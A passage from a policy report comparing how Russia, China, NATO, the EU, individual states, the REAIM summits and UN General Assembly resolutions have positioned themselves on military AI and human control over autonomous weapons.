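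The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), a legal analysis from a centre at the US military academy at West Point, describes the concept as internal guidance on human accountability. If that is right, it could be the nearest Russian equivalent to Directive 3000.09. But it could also be a general planning document that sets no rules for officers to follow, and it is impossible to tell which without the text.

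In August 2022 the state news agency TASS interviewed Vasily Yelistratov, the head of the Russian defence ministry's new AI department (TASS, 2022). He said that feedback from the troops in Ukraine was helping to make weapons "more efficient and smarter". That is development work, and nothing in the interview suggests that the department also checks whether a weapon is lawful.

Russia also has many technical standards covering terminology, system architecture and information management, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. TASS reported that the defence ministry had research under way to draft requirements for the information security of AI weapons. Such standards help different systems work together and keep intruders out, but they do not specify when a person must approve an attack.

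### Russia's case against new rules

Russia explains its position far more fully than China does, in a series of CCW papers and UN submissions. Its core position has barely changed since 2021. It argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, that these weapons can spare civilians, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control.

Russia argues that IHL applies to every weapon, whatever the technology, so an indiscriminate attack is unlawful whether a soldier or a computer picks the target. It says the rules bind people, not machines, and the official who assigns the weapon its mission and orders its use is responsible for the result. On this view, a state that follows the law in good faith needs no special treaty. In *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), a paper for the CCW group, Russia opposed both a binding agreement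 and a moratorium. In another CCW paper, Russia (2024) repeated that the law "does not need to be adapted" to autonomous weapons.

But international humanitarian law does not specify how much human involvement is required, and many governments want a new rule that does. Treating existing law as sufficient lets each state decide for itself, which Russia openly accepts.

Russia also argues that bans are premature because states have not agreed on what they would be banning. Russia (2018) wanted to separate existing, highly automated systems from future autonomous weapons, and to discuss only the latter. In its 2024 submission to the UN, Russia defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as an unmanned device "other than ordnance" that carries out missions "without any involvement of the operator".

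Russia's definition excludes radar-hunting munitions because they are ordnance, whereas the US directive treats them as autonomous weapons. The Russian definition might also exclude a reusable armed drone if an operator launched it and set its mission. In December 2025, defence minister Andrey Belousov said that Russian forces had begun to receive drones with "automatic target acquisition", as TASS reported in *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025). Russia could field any number of these drones and still say that it had no lethal autonomous weapons.

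In its 2025 submission, Russia claims that AI weapons could reduce harm to civilians caused by an operator's mistakes, mental or physical state, and "moral, religious, ethical attitudes". It adds that more accurate guidance would mean fewer accidental strikes on civilians. This is partly plausible, since tiredness and fear do lead to errors. The reference to moral attitudes is stranger. A machine without them would lack the hatred that can lead a soldier to kill civilians, but it would also lack the conscience that can lead a soldier to refuse an unlawful order.

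According to the Lieber Institute, civilian casualties from short-range drones in the war in Ukraine rose by 120 per cent in 2025, to 577 killed and 3,288 injured. It concludes that Russia's drones have undermined compliance with IHL. Some of these drones trail a fibre-optic cable that lets the operator see the target and break off the attack until the last moment. Russian forces have used them to deliberately hunt civilians, which is strong evidence that human control does not guarantee lawful conduct. But because people were choosing the targets, we can infer little from these attacks about whether a more autonomous drone would kill fewer civilians.

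### What Russia means by control

Russia calls human control an important constraint on AI weapons, but wants each state to choose its form. In the 2025 submission it lists these ways to exercise control:

- greater reliability and fault tolerance
- limits on the types of target
- limits on how long, where and on what scale the weapon operates
- timely intervention and deactivation
- testing
- allowing only trained people to operate the weapon
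- checks on the production of parts and of the finished weapon
- checks on the sorting and disposal of parts

Some of these happen in a factory, years before anyone fires the weapon. Limits on targets and area constrain an attack, and other governments also favour them, but a commander can set them and then play no further part.

In the same submission, Russia proposes a stricter requirement that a weapon's control system allow "a human operator or the upper-level control system" to intervene and, if necessary, deactivate it. The requirement is weakened by the fact that the upper-level system could itself be software. In the newest full statement of its position, a working paper submitted to the UN in June, Russia (2026) weakens it further by listing intervention and deactivation only among the "possible methods" of control. As with China, this is probably not a formal retreat, since Russia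 refers in the paper to its earlier submission for its principles.

The English translations, which Russia labels unofficial, obscure part of its argument. In the original of the 2025 submission, *Документ Российской Федерации во исполнение резолюции ГА ООН 79/239*, the word for human control is *kontrol*, which usually means checking or supervision. The "direct control" that Russia considers optional is *upravlenie*, meaning steering or command. Russia's position seems contradictory in English, but it makes sense in Russian as supervision without hands-on steering. Three other passages also differ between the Russian and the English.

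| Meaning of the Russian | English translation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in "realistic" operational conditions | Tests in "real operation environment" | The English could mean tests in actual combat |
| Checks on sorting out defective parts | "Control over presorting" | The English hides an ordinary quality check |
| Russian legislation "takes full account" of the CCW's 2019 guiding principles | Legislation "fully provides for" them | The English suggests that the principles are already law |

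### Why Russia rejects "responsible" AI

Russia objects to the whole vocabulary of responsible military AI. In the June 2026 paper, Russia asks who decides whether a state's use is "responsible" or "irresponsible", and by what criteria. Russia suspects that a group of leading countries want complete freedom for themselves and limits for countries they consider "undesirable".

The question about criteria is reasonable, since Liivoja's comparison also found that states use the same labels for different things, but Russia does not propose clearer criteria. It rejects "meaningful human control" as a political term and objects to "reliability, explainability and traceability" as subjective, yet it lists greater reliability among its own methods of control. The most likely explanation is that Russia accepts reliability as a goal a state may choose, but not as a standard by which others may judge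 that state.

Russia calls bringing ethics and human rights law into the talks "counterproductive". It says that states should regulate their own companies and that any exchange of information should be voluntary. It also points out, correctly, that Article 36 does not prescribe a method for legal reviews or oblige states to share the results.

Russia wants talks on autonomous weapons to stay in the CCW's expert group, where decisions need consensus and Russia can therefore block any it opposes. It is open to discussing other military AI in the UN Disarmament Commission. It opposes a new UN working group, partly because the UN is short of money. It calls the REAIM summits "destructive" because a limited group of countries might later present the results to everyone else as finished rules.

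In September 2026 the CCW's expert group adopted a report by consensus. The following week, at the preparatory committee for the review conference, Russia welcomed the report but said its position on possible regulation "remains unchanged". It said it did "not see any convincing arguments" for additional restrictions and that the forms of human control "should be left up to states to decide". These quotations come from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript that is not an official record.

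The September report weakens one of Russia's arguments. In June, Russia said talks on bans were premature until states agreed on a basic common language. According to the group's chair, the report contains an agreed description of lethal autonomous weapons. Russia joined that consensus but still held that such talks were premature, so the lack of a definition was probably never its main objection.

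### What binds the Russian armed forces

Russia's UN papers, like China's, create no duties for its soldiers. In its 2025 submission, Russia says its forces follow the IHL rules in federal law and ministry regulations, and that all personnel are trained in them. The Lieber Institute notes that Russian criminal law also punishes breaches of IHL. These rules apply to AI weapons because they apply to every weapon. The 2022 concept may add something specific to AI weapons, but Russia has published no rule that shows this.

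Russia told the CCW group in 2021 that it has a "nationwide system" for monitoring compliance with Article 36, which requires legal reviews of new weapons. It did not name the body in charge, describe the steps or give an example of a weapon that had failed a review. It also has not published an approval procedure for autonomous weapons.

The Kremlin said in December 2025 that Russia's state armaments programme for 2027–2036 would make wide use of AI, according to TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems*. The programme's priorities include drones, air defence and strategic nuclear forces.

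### Where China and Russia agree and differ

| Question | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Does IHL apply to AI weapons? | Yes | Yes |
| Should there be new international rules? | Yes, by broad consensus | No new restrictions, though it would accept guiding principles and recommendations |
| Is "responsible" use a good standard? | Uses the term itself | Rejects it |
| Do human rights belong in the discussion? | Military AI should respect them | "Counterproductive" |
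| Should states hold back in research? | Asked for "self-restraint" in 2021 | Opposes limits that impede technological progress |
| Is REAIM a useful forum? | Takes part, but did not sign in 2026 | "Destructive" |
| Should states restrict access to AI technology? | No, all countries have a right to technological progress | No, all countries should have equal access |

Both governments prefer the CCW and consensus, which gives each of them a veto. Both also dislike technology controls, and neither lets outsiders see the rules its own forces follow. They differ mainly over new law. At the September meeting, China told the United Nations committee that it "supports continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention", a position Russia would be unlikely to endorse.

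It is hard to judge how much that difference matters. As long as Russia or another state blocks binding rules, China can support them in general without having to accept any particular one. Still, some weapons that Russia's wording allows could go against China's 2021 paper. For example, a swarm of armed drones that can be called back by an automated command network, but not by a person, could satisfy Russia's 2025 submission, which accepts intervention by a higher-level control system. China's paper asked for efforts to ensure that humans could suspend a weapon at any time, so a state that built the swarm without trying to give anyone that power would have ignored China's advice.

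## What have NATO, the EU and their members declared?

NATO and the EU share 23 members but have declared quite different things about military AI. NATO has principles for using it and has not called for a ban on any autonomous weapon. The EU favours banning some autonomous weapons but has hardly any power over its members' armed forces.

### NATO's six principles

NATO's defence ministers adopted an AI strategy in October 2021. The full text is not public, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute pointed out, but the summary NATO released defines all six of the strategy's principles.

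| Principle | What members undertake, shortened | Pentagon counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Follow national and international law, including IHL and human rights law, "as applicable" | None |
| Responsibility and accountability | Use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | Responsible |
| Explainability and traceability | Make AI "appropriately understandable and transparent", with procedures for reviewing and verifying it | Traceable |
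| Reliability | Give AI explicit, well-defined uses, and test its safety, security and robustness within them throughout its life | Reliable |
| Governability | Build AI for its intended functions, with "appropriate human-machine interaction", so that people can detect and avoid unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves | Governable |
| Bias mitigation | Take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias in AI and its data | Equitable |

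NATO's principles are promises about the members' own conduct, unlike most of what China and Russia have published. They cover "all types of AI applications", so a program that proposes targets to a commander falls under them but not under US Directive 3000.09.

The word "appropriate" or "appropriately" softens three of the six principles, and the summary does not specify who decides what is appropriate. NATO calls the list a "baseline" that does not affect existing national and international obligations, so members can set stricter rules for themselves.

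### The review board and its missing standard

In October 2022 the ministers set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with one nominee from each member, to put the principles into practice. Its main task was to write a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO planned this as a "process standard", which would cover how a team builds and tests a system but would not necessarily set a limit such as a maximum error rate.

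The board has much less influence over members than over NATO's own organisation. Project leaders inside NATO must periodically assess their own work against the principles, and NATO bodies will have to follow the certification standard once it exists, but national governments "may choose" to use the board's tools. Members own nearly all the alliance's weapons, so the compulsory requirements do not apply to most of them. The board must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to the adoption of AI.

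Work on the standard began on 7 February 2023, and NATO (2023) expected to complete it by the end of that year. In May 2024, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, by the NATO adviser Nguyen (2024), still listed turning the principles into standards and assessments as one of the board's tasks. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), updated on 30 November, includes the start of the work but not its completion. NATO may have finished the standard without announcing it, but an unpublished standard would do little to build public trust, which is one of the board's aims.

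### From principles to speed

In July 2024, NATO's leaders endorsed a revised strategy. They again released only a summary, with "few details" according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). The revision keeps the six principles and adds generative AI, which NATO wants to use "as soon as possible" where applicable. Its desired outcomes include assessment templates, review processes and the main elements of an alliance-wide testing system. Allied test facilities "need to be able to determine" whether an AI application is safe and consistent with the principles. The summary gives no date for any of these goals.

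NATO's newer plans mostly concern speed. In June 2025 its leaders endorsed a Rapid Adoption Action Plan, under which armed forces should take new technology into service within 24 months at most. Members are also asked to "accept risk". At the Ankara summit in July 2026, the leaders added a package to help newer suppliers expand production and announced more than $40 billion over five years for defences against drones. NATO has also made some progress on testing, with a range in Latvia beginning its first test campaign for uncrewed systems in March 2026.

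The principles still apply, but they set no numerical targets, so it is much easier to tell when a member misses the speed target than when it breaches a principle.

### Working out the overlap with the Pentagon's list

NATO's list and the Pentagon's share five of six headings, an overlap of 0.83. The sixth, lawfulness, is only in NATO's list. Repeating the calculation with individual commitments gives a finer result, and the table shows one reasonable way to divide the two texts into commitments. Two commitments match loosely if they are about the same thing, and strictly if the same conduct would satisfy both.

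| Heading | NATO | Pentagon | Loose matches | Strict matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Responsibility | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Traceability | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reliability | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Governability | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bias | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

With loose matching, the Pentagon and NATO documents share 10 of 13 commitments, or 0.77. With strict matching, they share 8 of 15, or 0.53. The difference comes entirely from traceability. The Pentagon wants the relevant staff to understand the technology, while NATO wants the application itself to be understandable. An untrained crew using a well-explained targeting tool would fail the Pentagon's test but arguably pass NATO's. The Pentagon also asks for auditable data sources and documentation, while NATO refers more loosely to "review methodologies, sources, and procedures".

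Even 0.53 is high for two documents from different bodies, most likely because NATO's drafters worked from the American text. Both lists call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", "explicit, well-defined" uses and the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and two groups would be unlikely to arrive at these phrases separately. The Pentagon's list was 20 months older, and NATO says it developed its list from "Allied approaches". Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, described "responsible AI" as the Pentagon's framework for its work both at home and with allies. Breaking Defense later reported, in *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency — even allies*, that the Pentagon was also preparing a version of its responsible AI checklist for allies.

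So the score mainly measures American influence on a NATO document, and is poor evidence that 30 or so governments thought about the problem and came to the same view.

Endorsement of NATO's principles is also poor evidence of how a country will act. Suppose the United States and Germany both consider buying a munition that searches an area for tanks and attacks them without further orders. The munition is lawful and well tested, and its operators can switch it off. Both countries could buy it under NATO's principles. The Pentagon would put it through two rounds of senior review, while a German government opposed to such weapons could refuse to buy it. The two countries would still have the same score against NATO's list, because both endorsed it.

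The score can also fall while conduct stays the same. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. If these four standards replace the Pentagon's five principles in the calculation, only reliability and controllability match a NATO heading, and the overlap drops to 2/8, or 0.25. Adding the memorandum's demands for lawfulness and accountability raises it to 4/8. As far as outsiders can tell, the 2023 procedure for approving autonomous weapons has not changed.

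### What the EU has declared, and whom it binds

The EU's AI Act is binding but excludes military AI. Under Article 2(3), as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, it does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". One reason given in the preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, is that the EU treaty leaves national security to the member states. The preamble also calls public international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. The exclusion was still complete in September 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

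The word "exclusively" means that the Act still applies to a program sold to both an army and a hospital. A purely military system that is later put to civilian use poses a problem, because it will not have gone through the Act's conformity assessment. In Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that checking it at that point is too late, since regulators can no longer fully examine how developers collected the data and trained the model. Another interviewee, Gambula, replies that military procurement and certification standards are "de facto mandatory". They may be, but defence authorities set those standards for themselves.

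Without the AI Act, the EU's position on military AI rests on texts of very different force.

| Text | Position | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Council conclusions | A common political line agreed by ministers | Nobody in law |
| European Parliament resolutions | Start negotiations on a ban on fully autonomous weapons | Nobody |
| EU statements in the CCW | Two tiers: ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest | Nobody; the EU is not even a party to the CCW |
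| European Defence Fund regulation | No EU money for certain lethal autonomous weapons | The European Commission and anyone who applies for a grant |

The European Parliament has used the strongest language. In 2018 it called for an international ban on autonomous weapons that strike without meaningful human control, and in 2022 it insisted on negotiations for a binding treaty. But it cannot negotiate a treaty itself or command any army.

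The Defence Fund rule is the only one of the four with legal force. The Fund has about €9.5 billion for joint research and development in 2021–2027. Article 10(6) of *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) bars the Fund from financing the development of "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control" over selecting and engaging targets "when carrying out strikes against humans". All 27 governments voted for the regulation. Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, a paper for the British disarmament group Article 36, calls the regulation the first legally binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons.

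The ban on funding is quite narrow:

- It requires only the "possibility" of control, so a weapon with an override that crews rarely use might qualify for money.
- It covers strikes against humans. The Parliament's first draft covered all "individual targets", but the final text would let the Fund support a weapon that hunts empty vehicles. A tank with a crew inside is a harder case, which the wording does not settle.
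- It still allows money for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures.
- It does not stop a member state from building the same weapon with its own money.

The procedure behind the rule is stricter than NATO's, in which project leaders assess themselves. Companies first assess the ethics of their own proposal and must list the functions that would be autonomous. If the AI supports human decisions, they must also explain how people will keep meaningful control over the most important parts. The Commission then screens each proposal with help from independent experts, examines the serious cases in more depth, and must reject any that it finds ethically unacceptable. The screening affects a lot of work, as the Fund's 2024 round supported 62 projects with close to €1 billion, according to the law firm CMS.

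Turek takes Article 10(6) as a sign that EU lawmakers found existing law insufficient, because the regulation already excludes weapons that international law prohibits. That seems right, and it contradicts Russia's claim that existing law needs no additions. Turek also observes that some governments voted for "meaningful human control" in the regulation after opposing the phrase in international talks. This is weaker evidence that they changed their minds, because a government gives up very little by accepting a condition on EU grants.

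The exclusion may not last either, because the Fund ends in 2027 and the Commission's plan for a European Competitiveness Fund, set out in EU Monitor's *Artikelen bij COM(2025)555*, would repeal the regulation that contains it. The exclusion would then lapse unless the new law repeats it. Member governments agreed part of their negotiating position in June 2026 (Council of the EU's *Regulation establishing European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)* (2026)).

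### How far the members disagree

Austria, which belongs to the EU but not to NATO, has pushed hardest for a treaty. In 2018 it joined Brazil and Chile in proposing that the parties to the CCW negotiate a binding instrument to guarantee meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons. In April 2024 it hosted a large conference in Vienna to build support for a treaty.

France, Germany and the Netherlands prefer the two-tier approach, which they proposed to the CCW in 2022 in a joint paper with Finland, Norway, Spain and Sweden. They would outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and regulate other autonomous weapons. The scope of the ban would depend on where a government draws the line between the tiers.

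In 2019 France's defence minister, Florence Parly, said that France refused to entrust the decision over life and death to a machine acting fully autonomously. Explaining this refusal in 2021, the ministry's ethics committee rejected "fully autonomous" lethal weapons, which could change their own rules of engagement without human approval, but accepted lethal weapons with some autonomous functions if commanders set the limits. Hardly any army would want a weapon of the forbidden kind, so the refusal barely restricts France. It still allows a military AI programme that Grantland and colleagues put at €2 billion by 2030, with a dedicated defence AI agency and a framework agreement with the French company Mistral.

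The Dutch government also distinguishes between fully and partially autonomous weapons. It has accepted that people can exercise meaningful control when they decide to launch a weapon against a defined type of target in a defined area, even if nobody can call it back. In 2022 it declared its support for binding international rules.

Germany's best-known statement is its 2021 coalition agreement, which rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are entirely outside human control and promised to work for an international ban. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, uses it to show how far Germany and the United States have diverged. But a coalition agreement is a political deal between parties, and a different coalition has governed Germany since 2025. The 2021 agreement is good evidence that allies have disagreed, but it doesn't establish what Germany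 would do now.

Britain has the most detailed rules of the group. Its 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean live supervision or just limits that people set in advance. JSP 936, a directive from November 2024, makes the 2022 principles compulsory inside the Ministry of Defence and makes named senior officers responsible for applying them. But Britain has long opposed a new treaty and argued that IHL is enough. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the new British government has "doubled down" on its military AI ambitions.

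Turkey, a NATO member outside the EU, has also opposed a treaty in the CCW talks, arguing that existing law is enough and that a ban would be premature. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not oblige it to review new weapons. It also has an industry to protect. The Turkish firm STM makes the Kargu-2, a small attack drone that UN investigators in Libya described in 2021 as a lethal autonomous weapon. STM says an operator has to choose the target.

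All the NATO members in this report endorsed the same six principles. They could do so without settling their disputes over whether a treaty is desirable, which weapons are unacceptable or when a person must approve an attack, because the principles do not cover those questions.

### When the largest member changes its policy

*Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, says that for several years Europeans could assume that American policy, and the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States, would comply with the principles. It argues that the second Trump administration has "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's strategy to compete with China. Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (September 2026) reported that both countries were resisting international rules on autonomous weapons.

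Formally, the principles have changed little. NATO decides by consensus, so the United States cannot repeal them alone, and the alliance still lists both strategies as current. The Pentagon has not clearly dropped its own version either. An undated web page from its AI office, CDAO, presents a toolkit for applying the "DoW AI Ethical Principles". DoW stands for Department of War, a name adopted in September 2025, so the office was still citing the principles after the change.

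But consensus protects only the text of the principles, and a government can stop acting on them without withdrawing its endorsement. The published summaries contain no penalty for ignoring the principles and no procedure for one member to demand evidence from another. Something similar has happened with civilian protection in war. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported that the United States sent no delegation when a multinational group on the subject met at NATO headquarters in September 2026, although it had co-founded the effort.

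The other members are still committed, because the principles do not make one country's promise depend on another's. A change in US policy does not release the Netherlands, but it may make the Dutch promise harder to keep. If the Dutch army buys an American targeting system whose maker no longer documents its training data, Dutch officers will struggle to show that the system is traceable, and the army may have no European product to buy instead. The GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* treats dependence on American cloud services, computing power and software as a major concern for European policymakers.

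Joint operations are harder to address because allies may have different rules for autonomous attacks. Oktenli imagines a shared network in which one ally requires a person to authorise every attack, another allows autonomous attacks inside an approved area, and a third treats the same attack as routine self-defence. A German sensor might find a target that an American drone then destroys within seconds. NATO's principles do not establish whether responsibility would lie with the country that owned the drone, the country that supplied the data or the commander who configured the network. Oktenli proposes that each country declare its threshold for human authorisation in machine-readable form before joining such a network. The network would apply the strictest threshold by default and record which one it used.

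NATO has coped with similar differences before. Many members have joined the treaty banning cluster munitions and the United States has not, but the treaty expressly allows its parties to fight alongside countries outside it. This works fairly well because it is usually clear whose aircraft dropped the bomb. In a shared AI network, several countries may contribute to one attack, and a cautious member might learn only afterwards that it had helped with a strike its own rules forbade. Oktenli's default would prevent this, but it would also let the most cautious ally slow down everyone else. A United States that puts speed first seems unlikely to accept that.

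## Which joint declarations and UN resolutions has each state backed?

Signatures seem easier to compare than wording, because a government either signed a text or did not. Since 2023, governments have been able to sign four joint declarations on military AI and have voted on at least five UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI or autonomous weapons. None of these texts is legally binding.

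### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States launched the Political Declaration in February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague, and issued a revised version that November. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law, describes it as part of a wider American effort to reach non-binding understandings on the proper uses of military AI. Many other states wanted a treaty instead.

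The revised version contains ten measures. Several closely follow the Pentagon's principles of 2020 on bias, well-defined uses, testing and the ability to switch a system off, so the overlap with the American position again mostly reflects who wrote the text. Others ask states to:

- take steps such as legal reviews to make sure their military AI complies with international law, IHL in particular;
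- have senior officials oversee AI whose use could have serious consequences, such as AI in weapons;
- train users to understand what a system can and cannot do.

The endorsers also pledge to carry out the measures and to release "appropriate" information about how they do so, which leaves each government to decide what is appropriate.

Britain, France, Japan and South Korea endorsed the declaration, while China and Russia did not. The United States has not formally withdrawn it, but related work seems to have declined. In February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn suggested in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that REAIM could take over some of the training and assistance "previously done" under the declaration.

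### The three REAIM texts

Each REAIM summit has ended with a text that governments could endorse. The figures for the first two come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary by RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies.

| Text | Main content | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action (The Hague, 2023) | Use military AI responsibly and lawfully; states are invited to write national strategies and principles | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
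| Blueprint for Action (Seoul, 2024) | Humans stay responsible and accountable; people are suitably involved in decisions on force; users can understand and trace what a system produces | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action (A Coruña, 2026) | Human responsibility for AI-powered weapons; clear chains of command; risk assessment, testing and training; some sharing of information | 35 at the close, 45 by July | No | No |

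The totals vary slightly between sources, partly because governments can add their names after a summit. Horowitz and Kahn, for example, count about sixty endorsements for each of the first two texts.

The texts became more specific over time. A government could satisfy the Call to Action by publishing a strategy, whereas the Pathways document lists things its armed forces should do. The Global Commission on REAIM, a group of experts, had made five core recommendations in September 2025, but RSIS found only two of them in the Pathways text: basing military AI on ethics and international law, and adopting national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life. The drafters left out a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. Anyone could have checked whether states had set up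 the forum and the network. RSIS thinks governments were wary of the cost.

### Who signed in A Coruña, and who did not

The number of signatories rose from 35 at the summit's close on 5 February 2026 to 40 by 26 February, according to RSIS, and by July the list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* had 45 names. Late signing therefore explains part of the initial gap with Seoul, but the July total is still well below Seoul's.

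Delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements, according to Dawn. Horowitz and Kahn write that a government unsure where it will stand with Washington in a year has reason to avoid a statement that Washington might oppose. They also note that the American and Chinese delegations were much smaller than in Seoul. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were also uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to hold themselves back while their adversaries do as they like.

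RSIS adds that the summit took place months later than planned and lost momentum. It rejects the theory that states had simply moved on to the UN, because the Netherlands and South Korea, which lead REAIM, also sponsored the UN resolutions on military AI. That argument is reasonable for the two sponsors, but other governments may have preferred to work through the UN.

Eight of NATO's 32 members are missing from Spain's list: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Montenegro, North Macedonia and the United States. The first five are also the only EU members missing.

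The eight states' absence is weak evidence that they reject what the Pathways text contains. All of them except the United States have kept their endorsement of NATO's principles, which overlap with much of the text. The countries closest to Russia may not have wanted to limit themselves or annoy Washington, but Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both signed. So did Ukraine, which is at war with Russia and has more reason than any other state to avoid limits.

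### The General Assembly resolutions

Every UN member can vote in the General Assembly, and no state has a veto. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on each draft in the autumn. The full Assembly then votes on the same text, usually in December. These are the results in the full Assembly:

| Resolution | Date | For | Against | Abstained | Main request or decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
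| 78/241, autonomous weapons | 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | The Secretary-General should collect views and write a report |
| 79/62, autonomous weapons | 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Hold consultations open to all UN members |
| 79/239, military AI | 24 December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 | The Secretary-General should collect views and write a report |
| 80/57, autonomous weapons | 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Parties to the CCW should work to complete a draft "with a view to future negotiations" |
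| 80/58, military AI | 1 December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Hold informal exchanges in Geneva |

Austria has led the series of UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. The first already had broad support, and Egypt's delegate argued in the committee debate that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill or harm people (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2023). The second went further by creating what Human Rights Watch (2024) called a new forum. Ninety-six states attended the resulting talks in May 2025.

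The third resolution was more modest. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained that it only encouraged states to hold "further exchanges" and scheduled no new talks. The coalition also pointed out that two months earlier, 42 states had said they were ready to start negotiations, which the Assembly did not request.

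A vote for resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), committed a state to little. In the full text, the Assembly "notes" the Secretary-General's call for a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, without endorsing it. It "reaffirms" that states must not use a weapon that cannot comply with IHL, which is already the law, and "calls upon" the parties to the CCW to keep working. The only thing it "decides" is to put the subject on the following year's agenda. A state could therefore vote for the resolution and still order autonomous drones without contradicting its vote.

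Countries continued to negotiate through the CCW. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November, a review conference committed them to developing rules by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The Assembly's 2025 resolution on military AI urged states to address both the opportunities and the risks, and arranged three days of talks for 2026. The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution but voted against this one, saying that it risked starting down a path towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) links this opposition to President Trump's aim of winning a race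 for global dominance in AI.

The First Committee has since voted again on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives a total that matches none of the earlier committee votes, so it almost certainly refers to the autumn 2026 vote. Support has therefore stayed at about the same level for four years.

### Where thirteen states stand

The table compares the most recent REAIM text with the two resolutions of December 2025. The votes come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, which names only the states that voted against or abstained. The table marks all other states "For or absent". Sixteen of the UN's 193 members took no part in each vote, so most states with that label will have voted in favour.

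| State | Pathways to Action (2026) | 80/57, autonomous weapons | 80/58, military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Not signed | Against | Against |
| China | Not signed | Abstained | For or absent |
| Russia | Not signed | Against | Against |
| France | Signed | For or absent | For or absent |
| United Kingdom | Signed | For or absent | For or absent |
| India | Not signed | For or absent | For or absent |
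| Israel | Not signed | Against | Against |
| Turkey | Signed | Abstained | For or absent |
| Pakistan | Signed | For or absent | For or absent |
| South Korea | Signed | For or absent | Sponsor |
| Japan | Signed | For or absent | For or absent |
| Brazil | Not signed | Sponsor | For or absent |
| Ukraine | Signed | For or absent | For or absent |

The United States, Russia and Israel have identical rows. In 2024, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed the resolution on autonomous weapons. Burundi, Israel and the United States joined them in 2025. The total in favour fell by only two, so the change in the American position is easy to miss from the totals alone.

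Six of the thirteen have not come up much so far:

- **India** has argued that treaty negotiations would be premature and wants the subject kept in the CCW. It was one of five states to vote against the first resolution in committee in 2023, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, but it neither opposed the 2025 text nor abstained on it.
- **Israel** holds that existing law is enough and opposes a new treaty.
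- **Pakistan** wants a treaty, and submitted its own proposal for one to the CCW's expert group in March 2023.
- **South Korea** has done more than most to organise the debate, as host of the 2024 summit and a sponsor of both resolutions on military AI. On autonomous weapons it has stayed close to the United States.
- **Japan** says it has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons. Like South Korea, it co-sponsored American draft articles in May 2023 that would have clarified existing IHL without creating a binding agreement.
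- **Brazil** has backed a binding treaty since its joint proposal with Austria and Chile in 2018.

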